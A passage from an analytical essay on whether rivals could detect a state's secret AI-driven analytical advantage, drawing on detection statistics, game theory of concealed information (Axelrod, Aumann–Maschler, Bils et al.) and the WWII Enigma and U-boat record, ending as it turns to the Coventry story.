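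A state's win rates before and after adopting AI can show whether it has improved only if the disputes were comparably difficult. Suppose a state wins 70% of easy disputes and 30% of hard ones. If half its disputes are easy, it wins 50% overall. If it becomes choosier about which disputes it enters, so that three-quarters are easy, it wins 60% without getting better at either kind. AI might have made it choosier, but so might a cautious new foreign minister.

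Five rounds of one trade dispute also provide less information than five unrelated disputes, because they share the same negotiators, the same economy and often the same grudge. If contests come in groups of five and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the observer needs three times as many contests, about 459 instead of 153.

Even a rival that overcame all this would have shown only that the state was winning more. A talented new leader, a stronger economy or a well-placed spy could explain the same record. Joseph and Malis built a mathematical model of this kind of inference, in which an audience sees a government get what it wanted and asks whether it did something in secret. The audience considers how likely the success was anyway and whether any public action could explain it. A visible explanation usually lowers suspicion, and in diplomacy one is nearly always available,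 because the minister really did make offers and threats.

But their model also implies a risk for the holder of the advantage. When secret action is unlikely to be exposed directly, an audience that sees a success without any public action to explain it will assume there was secret action. Joseph and Malis had in mind audiences that might punish a leader for a covert operation, but a rival looking for AI could reason the same way. If the neighbour suddenly agreed to a higher price before the minister had asked for one, its own officials would want to know why.

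### Where a pattern would show

These arguments are much weaker for decisions that a government makes often, in similar circumstances, with a clear record of the results. With two good moves a game, for example, Keren's chess player might well escape a test like Turk and Polson's, which looks only at the moves, but an opponent could still detect him from his results. If we treat his average scores as win rates, an opponent who knew he normally scored 0.515 would need only about 14 games, which he can play in a weekend, to notice that he was now scoring 0.822.

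With enough data, an outsider can find signs of insider trading in betting records. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir searched more than 93,000 markets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events under pseudonyms, for bets that were unusually large, well timed, one-sided and profitable. They flagged 210,718 cases of an account betting on a particular question, and those bets won 69.9% of the time. The win rate is high partly because profit was one of the criteria. It is more telling that the rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what randomly shuffled data produced.

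The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that 52% of long-shot bets on military events won, though prices implied a win rate of at most 35%. About 50 independent bets would be enough to detect a gap that size, according to the NIST formula.

Even here, the record doesn't show why a trader won. A highly accurate AI forecaster would leave much the same record of winning bets as a corrupt officer. Mitts and Ofir accept that they can't rule out coincidence, or see whether a winning bet was part of a larger strategy that lost money elsewhere. Their screen also misses anyone who deliberately keeps their bets small. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million trades and found that successful traders had a modest tendency to stay successful from month to month, but they warn that this may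 result from how the sample was selected.

The advantage is therefore easiest to detect where a government uses AI for the most decisions. If AI guided 1,000 similar customs decisions a year, another country that could see the results and knew the normal success rate could detect a rise from 50% to 60% within two months. The same improvement in handling crises might go unnoticed for a century because crises are much rarer.

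The size of the advantage also affects how easily it can be detected. With better forecasts, the gas minister in the earlier example made demands only when she had an 80% chance of success. If the neighbour knew that her demands normally succeeded half the time, 15 demands would be enough to make it suspicious. It would still have to work out whether she had remarkable advice or had stopped making demands she wasn't sure of.

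A big enough advantage might show in a single success. On February 28, 2026, 71 minutes before news broke of an American and Israeli strike on Iran, a new Polymarket account placed its first bet that the United States would attack by the end of that day. The market price implied a 17% chance, and the account made about $553,000. The bet is hard to dismiss as luck because of its timing and because the account was one of six new ones that made about $1.2 million between them. The win alone would be weak evidence, since a one-in-six bet wins fairly often and some of the nearly 50,000 accounts in the data will always look suspicious by chance.

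Governments can give themselves away like this too. Suppose the neighbour's cabinet secretly agrees to pay no more than $412 per thousand cubic metres of gas, and the minister selling the gas turns down every offer until it reaches $411. Say the neighbour had thought there was a 1% chance that she had a secret source of insight. If she would get this close to the limit half the time with such a source, and once in a thousand times without one, the neighbour's estimate should rise to 83%. A decade of ordinary wins would have raised it much less. But the neighbour would probably first suspect that one of its own ministers had leaked the limit.

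## How much can the holder act on before the pattern shows?

The gas minister could have avoided suspicion by settling for $400 instead of holding out for $411. On a contract for 5 billion cubic metres a year, that would have cost her country $55 million a year. Restraint means not acting on good information so that the rival does not infer its source. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied when restraint is worthwhile, usually with codebreakers, spies or insider traders in mind.

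### Saving a surprise for high stakes

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers a resource such as a cracked code or a double agent, which its owner may lose by using it. He illustrates the choice of when to use it with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes of one event and waiting for a better roll costs money. A player who acts on every roll earns $7 on average, and one who waits for a three or more earns $8.25. A player who waits for a six loses $3, because waiting costs more than the prize is worth. Axelrod proves that the best policy in his model is always to act when the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise wait.

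Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extend the model to computer attacks. They define a resource's stealth, *S*, as the chance that it still works next time if its owner uses it now, and its persistence, *P*, as the chance that it still works next time if the owner doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* the value of a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

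*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

Solving for *V* gives *qG* ÷ [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)], and the owner picks the threshold that maximizes it. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *P* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.9. If using the resource nearly always ruins it (*S* = 0.1), the owner should act only when the stakes are 3 or higher, and *V* is 4.29. If using it adds no risk (*S* = 0.8), the owner should act every time, and *V* is 12.50.

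Low persistence is also a reason to act early, since the owner has little reason to save something that will soon stop working. Rare events with huge stakes are a reason to wait. For example, if the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and *S* is 0.4, the owner should act only on the top three. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it should act on the top four.

The win-rate calculation in the previous section treated all contests alike, but a holder following Axelrod's policy behaves normally in small disputes and uses its advantage in large ones. This should worry a rival, because the rival's records come mostly from small disputes, when the holder had reason not to use its advantage. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

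### Information that leaks through use

Axelrod's resource either survives or is lost, but private knowledge can also leak gradually. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such gradual leaks in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They wanted a framework for repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015).

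*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) explains the theory with a small game. Before play starts, a fair coin selects state A or state B, and only the informed player learns which. In every round he chooses top or bottom while his rival chooses left or right. He earns 1 if the choices are top and left in state A, or bottom and right in state B. Otherwise he earns 0. The rival loses whatever the informed player earns. Both players see each other's choices, but the rival doesn't see the payoffs.

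Suppose the informed player uses his knowledge openly, playing top in state A and bottom in state B. In the first round his rival can only guess, so the informed player earns 1/2 on average. But his choice reveals the state to her. If he played top, she plays right from then on, and he earns nothing more.

He could instead ignore what he knows and choose top or bottom at random each round. He would earn 1/4 a round on average, whatever the rival does. The two approaches give equal totals after two rounds, but after 100 rounds he would have earned 25 by ignoring the information and still only 1/2 by using it openly. If he knew the game would end after 100 rounds, he could ignore the information for 99 rounds and use it in the last, for a total of 25.25.

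Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the most that the informed player can secure per round in the long run in any game of this type. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gives to state A, and let *u*(*p*) be what the informed player can secure per round if he ignores his knowledge. In the game above, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. The long-run maximum is the concave envelope of *u*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. On a graph, it has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. The curve *p*(1 − *p*) is already concave, so the envelope is the curve itself, and the informed player can't do better than reveal nothing.

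When the curve has dips, he can do better by revealing part of what he knows. The table shows his payoffs in a second game from Renault, in which the rival has three options.

| State and informed player's choice | Rival plays left | Rival plays middle | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If he reveals the state, the rival plays middle in A or left in B and loses nothing. If he reveals nothing, she plays right and loses nothing on average. But suppose he picks top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeats that choice for ever. A rival who sees top thinks that state A has a 75% chance. She would lose an average of 3 a round by playing left, and 1 by playing middle or right. If she sees bottom, she faces the same problem with the states reversed. He therefore gains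 at least 1 a round on average, because right no longer averages out to zero and she still doesn't know the state well enough to pick the option that would lose her nothing.

The proof relies on a limit to how much the rival's belief can move. The informed player's choices can move that belief from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, or to any other beliefs that average 1/2. But a probability between 0 and 1 can't keep moving forever. Once the belief settles, the informed player's choices no longer depend on what he knows, so he earns only what he could have earned by ignoring that knowledge.

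Sandomirskiy studies games that would be fair without the secret, so everything the informed player wins comes from his information. When such a game has a finite number of options, his total winnings grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long only about doubles the most he can win. In some of these games the total never passes a fixed limit. One is a model of share trading in which prices move only in whole steps, which forces an insider to reveal a lot with each profitable trade.

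These results assume that the rival sees every move clearly and that both players are patient. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) drops both assumptions. In one example, an attacker knows which of two invasion sites suits his forces, while the defender sees only noisy signs of his preparations. How freely the attacker uses his knowledge depends on his discount rate times the variance of the noise, divided by the resources he can commit. If this number is large enough, he acts as he would in a game played only once. Otherwise, he holds back while the defender is unsure and gives up his advantage gradually.

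The discount rate in Anderson and Smith's model includes the chance that the game will soon end. A holder of secret AI should favour using its information freely, because it may have only months before rivals catch up and because the outcomes of crises and major negotiations are extremely noisy. If a rival would need decades to notice a modest improvement, the holder usually has no need to hide its advantage by ignoring good advice. This reasoning doesn't carry over to frequent decisions with clear results, such as customs checks or trades, where a rival could notice an improvement sooner.

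### When the ability itself is secret

In all these repeated games, the rival knows that the other player has private information, but the neighbour in the gas talks doesn't know whether the minister has remarkable AI at all. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) studies this kind of secret. It quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve and found it harder to hide this than to return the ball. He saved what he knew for points that could decide the match.

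In the model, a target learns a fact in each round and sends a message that a spy may be able to read. The target prefers true messages because lying carries a penalty, but it also wants to mislead the spy. The spy then picks a position between 0 and 1, and does better the closer that position is to the truth. A spy that can't read the messages always picks the midpoint, so any other position reveals that the spy can read them.

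Suppose a lie costs the target 0.2, on a scale where the spy's move can do at most 1 unit of harm, and both sides value the next round at 90% of the present one. If the target begins with a 50% suspicion that the spy is listening, solving the model gives this sequence:

| Round, if the spy has not yet acted | Target's suspicion | Chance that the target tells the truth | Chance that a listening spy acts |
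|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 46% |
| 2 | 35% | 96% | 62% |
| 3 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Each round in which the spy doesn't act makes the target less suspicious and more honest, which makes acting more tempting. The spy's timing has to be unpredictable, because if the target knew that the spy would wait until round three, it could safely tell the truth in the first two rounds, and the spy would then want to act earlier. So a quiet period gives a rival some evidence that nobody is listening, but not proof.

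After exposure, the target tells the truth only 60% of the time, and listening is worth just 4% of what it would be worth against a fully honest target. The spy hesitates to act because of this loss. But the model assumes that a single bold move always exposes the spy, whereas a minister who wins a good gas contract might just be lucky. Bils and colleagues say their assumption doesn't fit cases such as the breaking of Enigma, and they planned to relax it. If success could be luck, the spy would have less reason to wait.

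*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a rival who allows for lucky guesses. She keeps a running estimate of how often the other player guesses her moves correctly, and leaves for good when it exceeds a limit. Suppose she starts as if she had seen one correct guess in six, and her limit is 25%. A correct first guess would raise her estimate to 2/7, or 29%, and she would leave.

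The best response depends on the player's patience. If he values the next round at less than 62% of this one, he should guess correctly at once and let his rival leave. Between 62% and 82%, he should guess wrongly once on purpose, which lets him guess correctly twice before she leaves. Above 82%, he should keep her playing forever by failing deliberately three times for each further success, so that he ends up being right a quarter of the time, the highest rate she will tolerate.

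Wang acknowledges that the rival in this model is mechanical. A thoughtful rival might notice a regular pattern of three failures and a success and ask whether an ordinary guesser could produce it. All successes are also worth the same in the model, but a real holder would choose to fail in unimportant cases. And the threat to leave is often weak in diplomacy, since a country that needs gas in December can't easily stop talking to the country that has it.

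How much a holder should hold back now to keep its advantage hidden depends on how long its lead will last. Suppose a laboratory expects to be ahead for ten months and its government has a major negotiation every six months. The government will have one or two chances to use the lead, so giving up the first to protect a third makes no sense.

### Giving success another explanation

A holder can also act on its information and hide the reason with a cover story, a visible alternative explanation for a success that came from secret information. Joseph and Malis, whose model of unexplained success appeared in the previous section, show how much a cover story can help. A holder of secret AI especially needs one, because the AI's analysis leaves so little direct evidence that a rival has to judge from the holder's results.

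Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the minister has a secret source. She would win a certain concession 50% of the time with a source and 5% of the time without one. If she wins it without any visible effort, the neighbour's estimate should rise to 53%. Now suppose she first brings in a famous negotiator, who would succeed 40% of the time on his own. If she would have hired him with or without a secret source, and his success is independent of the source's, her win raises the neighbour's estimate to only 16%.

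The negotiator doesn't have to be useful, as long as the neighbour believes he might be. But if the neighbour knows he is useless, hiring him looks like a cover story and makes the minister more suspicious. Visible activity can also attract attention before the result is known. In Joseph and Malis's model, an audience that sees a government take public action becomes more suspicious at first, and becomes less suspicious only if the policy succeeds.

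Joseph and Malis's main historical case is the CIA operation that helped force out President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in June 1954. The agency trained and armed 480 Guatemalans in neighbouring countries, while the Eisenhower administration took public measures against his government. Joseph and Malis argue that a wish to remove Arbenz can't fully explain those measures. Officials pointed to the measures when denying responsibility for the secret operation, and observers at the time found this convincing.

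In *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) ask which actions public information could justify. They give the example of Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in ImClone shortly before bad news about the company became public. She said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said this agreement was invented. A genuine one would have been the kind of public justification Cheng and colleagues mean.

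In one model of deniable action, someone sees public evidence, receives a secret message and then acts in view of an observer. The observer knows what she would do by default and doesn't know her exact preferences, except that she prefers higher actions when the true state is higher. Her action is deniable if the public evidence alone could justify it for some preferences she might have. If that evidence points clearly in one direction, the secret message can make her response stronger or weaker but can't move it to the other side of her default.

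In the gas talks, suppose the minister would normally keep last year's price. If newspapers report that the neighbour's storage is low, she can deniably ask for a little more or a lot more, and her intercepts can help her decide how much. If newspapers report that storage is full, she can't deniably raise the price, even if she has secretly learned that the reports are wrong. Evidence that doesn't point up or down, such as a report most likely to appear when storage is at a middling level, gives her complete freedom in the model, because the observer can always imagine preferences that would explain what she did.

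This is a weak test of deniability because it covers whether an action could be justified but not how likely it was. A minister could pass it a hundred times in a row and still have an implausible record. But the test does suggest a practical use for AI. Once the minister has decided on a high price because of an intercepted call, her AI can search for public facts that support the same decision. The newspaper notice about a road closure near the storage site, from an earlier example, might be enough. If no public fact supports the decision, she has to decide whether the gain is worth the suspicion.

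### What exposure would cost

The spy Bils and colleagues describe loses almost all of the advantage when the target finds out. The same is true of a codebreaker, because a government that learns someone is reading its cipher can replace it and make its new messages unreadable. But the neighbour can't take back ten years of recorded phone calls, even if it repairs the cracked compressor, sends a different negotiator and stops discussing gas by phone. The recordings would still show how its officials bargain, whom they trust and what they do when supplies run short.

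In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, AI analysis of stored data has high stealth, because much of its value survives exposure. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from three to one, so the holder should act every time. It also more than doubles the value of the resource, from 4.29 to 9.46. Persistence may be low as well, because rivals are improving their own AI. If the advantage has a 40% chance of lasting until the next decision when unused and a 30% chance when used, the holder should again act every time under the formula. On these illustrative figures, the holder of an AI advantage seems to need less restraint than a codebreaker.

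Exposure would still hurt a holder that depended on new data. The neighbour could move its discussions to closed rooms or fill its phone lines with false calls. It might also spend more on its own AI, which would reduce the holder's lead, or refuse to haggle and insist on a price formula tied to a public market.

The neighbour can do this damage even if it guesses the wrong cause. If it blamed the $411 offer on a leak, it would change its phones and restrict who knew its limit. The minister's AI would remain secret, but she would lose access to the calls that had revealed the figure. So the holder should limit how often it acts on insights that a rival could trace to a live source, especially exact numbers. It can act more freely on judgements drawn from old archives or public records, because the rival can do less to cut off those sources.

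Restraint also causes a problem inside the holder's own government, because if only a few people may know why a recommendation is good, everyone else has to take it on trust. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes American war games in which many participants knew nothing about a secret capability except that they should assume it worked. One game designer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A minister who tends to dismiss unwelcome analysis will find it easier to do so if nobody will tell her where the analysis came from.

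### When a holder might want its lead known

A state that keeps its advantage secret can't use it to deter anyone. Green and Long compare this to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to prevent an attack because the Soviet Union has not announced it. They recommend that governments consider how unique a capability is and how easily an adversary could counter it.

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. Such interception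 was not unique, and the Soviet Union would have needed a lot of time and money to change its communications system.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) applies the argument to long peacetime rivalries and finds that states are more likely to signal a capability that others could duplicate and that an adversary would struggle to counter. AI analysis of old data is quite hard to counter, since the rival can't take the data back. Whether others could duplicate it depends on how soon they will have similar AI. A holder that expects to be the only one with this capability for years has more to lose by revealing it than one whose rivals are four months behind.

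The main benefit of revealing the lead would be deterrence. A state planning a surprise attack might abandon it if it believed that an enemy could infer the plan from scattered records. In negotiations, a neighbour that thought the minister already knew its limit might stop bluffing and settle sooner. According to CSBA, an American defence research institute, selective disclosure can also lead a competitor to spend money on countermeasures. If the neighbour's officials had to meet in person every time they discussed gas, the disclosure alone would have slowed their work.

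But the rival has to believe the claim. Any government can say that its AI is years ahead, and Green and Long expect adversaries to doubt claims about a secret capability. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might teach the rival how to respond. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it to Moscow, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

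One compromise is to reveal what a capability can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding it misleading technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that states can reveal what a capability does without revealing how, and adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it. AI largely avoids this problem, since an agency can test it in private.

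A holder of secret AI could give a rival a few accurate forecasts about public events, sealed before the events and opened afterwards. This would show that its judgement was good without revealing its model or sources. The rival might respond by working harder on its own AI, which makes this a poor choice early in a long lead. Near the end of a lead, the holder has less secrecy to protect, but an advantage that is about to disappear won't deter anyone for long.

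## What happened when states held secret analytical advantages before?

In the Battle of the Atlantic, the German submarine (U-boat) campaign against Allied shipping, Britain and the United States had to choose almost daily between using a secret source and protecting it. U-boats reported their positions in messages enciphered on Enigma machines. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading these messages in May 1941, lost access in February 1942 when Germany improved the U-boats' machine, and regained it that December. When the Allies learned a U-boat's position, they could steer ships around it, try to sink it, or do nothing.

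The Allies could reroute a convoy around waiting U-boats within hours. At 10:40 on October 12, 1941, Bletchley Park told the Admiralty where four U-boats were waiting. The Admiralty warned Washington half an hour later, and by 13:15 the US Navy had ordered convoy SC 48 to change course. Three days later the convoy met another U-boat by chance and lost three ships. The codebreakers read that U-boat's orders 26 hours too late.

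### What 43,272 messages show

Oehlen, whose estimate of 421 ships saved appeared earlier, matched 43,272 decrypted messages to the 676 U-boats that went on patrol between December 1942 and May 1945. About 30% of the messages gave a location. His event study compares U-boats whose positions the Allies had just read with others on patrol the same day whose positions they had not read for at least five days. It follows both groups from five days before the message to five days after. It allows for lasting differences between U-boats and for anything that affected all of them on a given day, such as the season.

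On average, U-boats sank 0.89 merchant ships per 100 days at sea. After the Allies read a U-boat's position, its sinking rate fell by 0.72, or about 80%, for at least five days. The U-boat's chance of surviving those five days fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so the Allies sank about one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they read.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because 80% is a relative change and 1.1 points is an absolute one. A U-boat on patrol had a 0.68% chance of being sunk each day, or about 3.4% over five days. An extra 1.1 points therefore raised its risk of being sunk over those five days by roughly a third.

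Oehlen estimated that rerouting saved about 322 ships. He got this figure by multiplying the fall of 0.72 per 100 days by six days and by 7,443 position reports. He then simulated the U-boat fleet without the extra U-boat losses. About six more U-boats would have been on patrol on an average day, and he estimates that they would have sunk 99 merchant ships in addition to the 601 that U-boats actually sank in this period.

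The causal claim assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the Allies had not read the message, the U-boat's success would have changed in the same way as that of the others. This could be false if, for example, U-boats tended to report their positions after a battle, when they had few torpedoes left. Oehlen found no significant difference in trends before the messages. His results also held when he dropped messages that mentioned a convoy, and when he adjusted for the U-boats in the first group being further west.

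His most convincing check uses messages that contained no location. Allied stations could take bearings on any radio signal, whatever its content, but U-boats sank about as many ships after sending these messages as before. So the drop came from what the Allies read, and not simply from the bearings they took.

German procedure provides separate evidence, because operators changed Enigma's inner settings only on odd dates, which made the keys for even dates easier to break. The Allies broke those keys eight hours faster on average, and U-boats hit 23% fewer merchant ships on even dates. U-boat losses showed no similar pattern.

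The total of 421 is less certain than the 80% fall, because it also depends on how a larger U-boat fleet would have performed. Leaving out the submarines that refuelled other U-boats makes the simulation's estimate too low, while leaving out the shrinking supply of merchant ships to attack makes it too high. As a rough check, Oehlen compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones around December 1942. This suggested that codebreaking cut losses by about 32%, while the simulation gave 40%.

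### Why the Allies might hold back

Oehlen's model of restraint has two periods. In the first, the Allies choose how many ships to save or U-boats to sink, and Germany sees the result plus some random noise. Germany then decides whether to pay for a better cipher, which would take away the codebreakers' advantage in the second period. Let *H* be the number the Allies would choose with codebreaking if they didn't need to keep it secret, and *L* the number they would choose without codebreaking. Let *n* be the width of the range of noise and *b* the weight they give to the second period. Their best choice in the first period is:

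*H* × [1 − *b*(*H* − *L*) ÷ 2*n*]

Suppose the Allies would aim to sink ten U-boats with codebreaking and four without, and care equally about both periods. If luck can add or subtract up to five, *n* is 10. Germany should change its cipher if it loses more than nine U-boats, because the Allies could not sink that many without codebreaking. If the Allies aimed for ten, there would be a 60% chance that Germany would change its cipher. They should aim for seven, which lowers the chance to 30%.

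If luck can add or subtract up to ten, they should aim for 8.5. Restraint then helps less, because lowering the target from ten to 8.5 reduces the chance of a new cipher only from 30% to 22.5%.

The German navy knew how many U-boats it had lost, but it could only guess how many merchant ships it should have sunk. The model therefore predicts that the Allies would reroute ships freely and be more careful about attacking U-boats. It also predicts less restraint near the end of the war, when the source had little future value, and more restraint from whichever ally depended on it most.

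The data fit all three predictions. When the Allies read a U-boat's position, the danger to it rose more in 1944–45 than in 1942–43. Most of the effect came from American waters. It was small and not statistically significant in waters Oehlen assigns to the British, who depended on Atlantic supplies for survival. The Allies also seem to have concentrated on the most dangerous commanders. Survival fell by 1.9 points for those with above-average records of sinking ships and barely fell for the rest.

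A shortage of aircraft and warships could produce some of the same patterns. A navy that can't attack everyone will go after the best commanders, and it will sink more U-boats as its radar and air cover improve. U-boats were also hard to find even when the Allies knew their positions. In June 1944, American aircraft needed five days to find U-860 after the Allies decrypted its report.

Oehlen replies that British waters were closer to airfields, so a shortage should have mattered least there. But he draws the boundary between British and American waters at the easternmost point where American forces sank a U-boat, so the "American" side also includes waters where the British were hunting. His data alone can't fully separate the effects of caution from those of a shortage.

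Written orders are stronger evidence of restraint. The Admiralty forbade any operation that might make the enemy suspicious. According to a 1945 report on the Mediterranean, the Allies attacked shipping only when they had "clearly a second source", such as a reconnaissance flight. Kenneth Knowles, an American naval intelligence officer, recalled that the British were "very cautious" and the Americans more aggressive.

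Oehlen estimates that about 80 more ships would have survived if the Allies had attacked U-boats as effectively throughout the period as they did in 1944–45. This is a rough upper limit on the number of ships lost because the Allies held back, since part of the later improvement came from better equipment. The estimate also assumes that Germany wouldn't have noticed.

### How the German navy explained its losses

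Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected several times that his ciphers had been broken. The Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, describes Dönitz's first serious scare. In September 1941, convoys were slipping past his patrol lines, and a British submarine surprised U-boats at a remote meeting place in the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz told the naval staff that either the ciphers were compromised or there was a traitor.

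Rear Admiral Erhard Maertens, who headed naval communications intelligence, led the inquiry. It examined four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | The inquiry's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of September 6 was surprisingly accurate about U-boats heading for the South Atlantic | Some had radioed from west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde meeting place | One submarine was hardly a trap, so it was probably checking likely supply points |
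| Britain captured a U-boat, U-570, and a supply ship | The crews had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British shipping order seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance and direction-finding could explain it |

Direction-finding means locating a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several stations. It was a plausible explanation because the Allies did use it. All four explanations were possible, but the inquiry assessed each piece of evidence separately. If each event had a 50% chance of happening when Enigma was secure and a 90% chance when it wasn't, and the events were independent, one event would raise an initial 10% suspicion that Enigma was insecure to only about 17%, while all four together would raise it to about 54%.

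Maertens knew that U-111 had sent a message arranging the Cape Verde meeting. But the British attack failed, and he couldn't believe they would have wasted such an opportunity if they had read the message. In fact they had read it and sent the submarine. Maertens also admitted that the British could read current messages if they had captured U-570's machine and documents intact, but he thought this unlikely. On October 24 he told Dönitz that the cipher did not appear to be broken.

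The investigators were also judging their own organisation's work. According to the Naval Submarine League, the staff who protected German naval ciphers belonged to the same section that attacked Allied ones. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* examines several of the navy's surviving investigations and concludes that their methods were flawed. Investigators dismissed fairly obvious signs of codebreaking and blamed Allied agents and, above all, radar.

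In 1943 Dönitz became worried again about Enigma's security, but radar was the main suspected cause of U-boat losses. German forces had found an advanced radar set in a British bomber that came down at Rotterdam, and papers from French Resistance stations showed that agents were reporting U-boat departures. Both discoveries explained some losses, so Maertens again concluded that Enigma was secure. Large successes against convoys in March reassured Dönitz, and he continued to blame radar after heavy losses in May. That month Ludwig Stummel, Maertens's former chief of staff, replaced him and also declared Enigma unbreakable.

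Much stronger evidence arrived that August. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for the US National Security Agency, reports that Allied forces appeared at every U-boat meeting place between August 3 and 11. An agent in Washington also warned that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), the U-boat command recorded the agent's warning but did little in response. The navy's security staff thought the Allies could not possibly be reading messages continuously. They accepted only that the Allies might have taken cipher material from a sunken U-boat, so they changed the settings and kept the cipher machine.

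In March 1944, Allied attacks at a meeting place in the Indian Ocean caused another crisis. According to Meyer, this led the German navy to introduce special settings for each U-boat.

German codebreaking also helped to mislead the inquiries. Oehlen notes that the British messages Germany decrypted gave only approximate U-boat positions, which suggested that the positions came from direction-finding. The U-boat command's war diary for May 1943, published by U-boat Archive, cites an Allied submarine situation report. A state with a secret analytical advantage can therefore mislead a rival that reads its messages by sending its own forces less precise information than it has.

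Meyer thinks historians underestimate how much the Germans suspected. In 1939 the army captured Polish documents containing decrypted Enigma messages, but it probably never told the navy. From 1943 the Germans behaved as if a large Allied organisation was attacking their ciphers. They banned sending some secrets by Enigma and split their traffic among more keys. But they mostly suspected traitors, and they never made the simple changes that would have stopped the Allies from reading their messages. In 1944 Lieutenant Frowein showed that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover its key. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late.

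The German navy could have used its own records to test its main suspect, direction-finding. It knew which messages contained positions and what each U-boat had sunk. On Oehlen's figures, U-boats should have sunk about 5.3 ships in the six days after every 100 position reports, but they sank about one. By the formula used earlier for counting wins, about 110 reports would have been enough to detect the drop, and the Allies were reading around 250 a month. Even if overlapping reports had tripled the number needed, six weeks of records would have been enough. Comparing these reports with messages that gave no position would then have cast doubt on direction-finding. The total number of ships lost was a noisy signal, as Oehlen says, but the navy had much better evidence in its files.

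### How the Allies caught Germany reading their cipher

Germany was meanwhile reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which Britain and the United States used to direct convoys. American naval codebreakers became suspicious on February 18, 1943, when U-boat Command rearranged three groups of submarines within about half an hour. The new patrol lines were well placed to catch convoy ON 166, which had just received orders to change course.

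Allied codebreakers reading German messages could not prove for three months that Germany was reading Allied codes too. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a wartime US Navy history, explains that a careful enemy hides its source, even from someone reading its messages. It says the best proof would be a German quotation traceable to a single Allied message. But the codebreakers had to fight their own side for convoy information, and nobody seemed to have a complete file of what the Allies had sent.

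In May they decrypted three German messages about convoys HX 237 and SC 129 and finally gained access to the convoy files. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* compares two reports of HX 237's position at the same moment. An Allied escort gave 43°56′N, 48°27′W and a speed of 9.5 knots, while U-boat Command gave 43°57′N, 48°25′W and 9.3 knots. The positions were less than two nautical miles apart, and the German one was simply the centre of a square on the German naval map.

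These squares were about six nautical miles wide. If U-boat Command had known only that the convoy was somewhere in an area 300 nautical miles across, it would have had a 1-in-2,500 chance of naming the right square. One such match is stronger evidence that the cipher had been broken than a long list of unlucky convoys. The Allies introduced a new cipher on June 10.

Germany had made the proof easier by doing less to disguise its source. Its U-boats were losing badly, and U-boat Command was sending them all the information it had. The US Navy history says that U-boat Command in effect sacrificed its best source when its fleet was too weak to benefit. A state in trouble may expose a secret analytical advantage in the same way.

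The British had recorded cases of compromise before May 1943, but nobody had acted on them, so the Allies were not simply better investigators. Their great advantage was that they could read the German messages and compare them with their own. A government looking for a rival's secret AI would need similar evidence, such as the rival's internal reports.

### The Coventry story

The best-known story of wartime restraint, that Winston Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect an intelligence source, is false. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham wrote that Churchill knew from Enigma that the Luftwaffe would bomb the city on November 14, 1940, and chose not to evacuate it. The raid killed more than 500 people.

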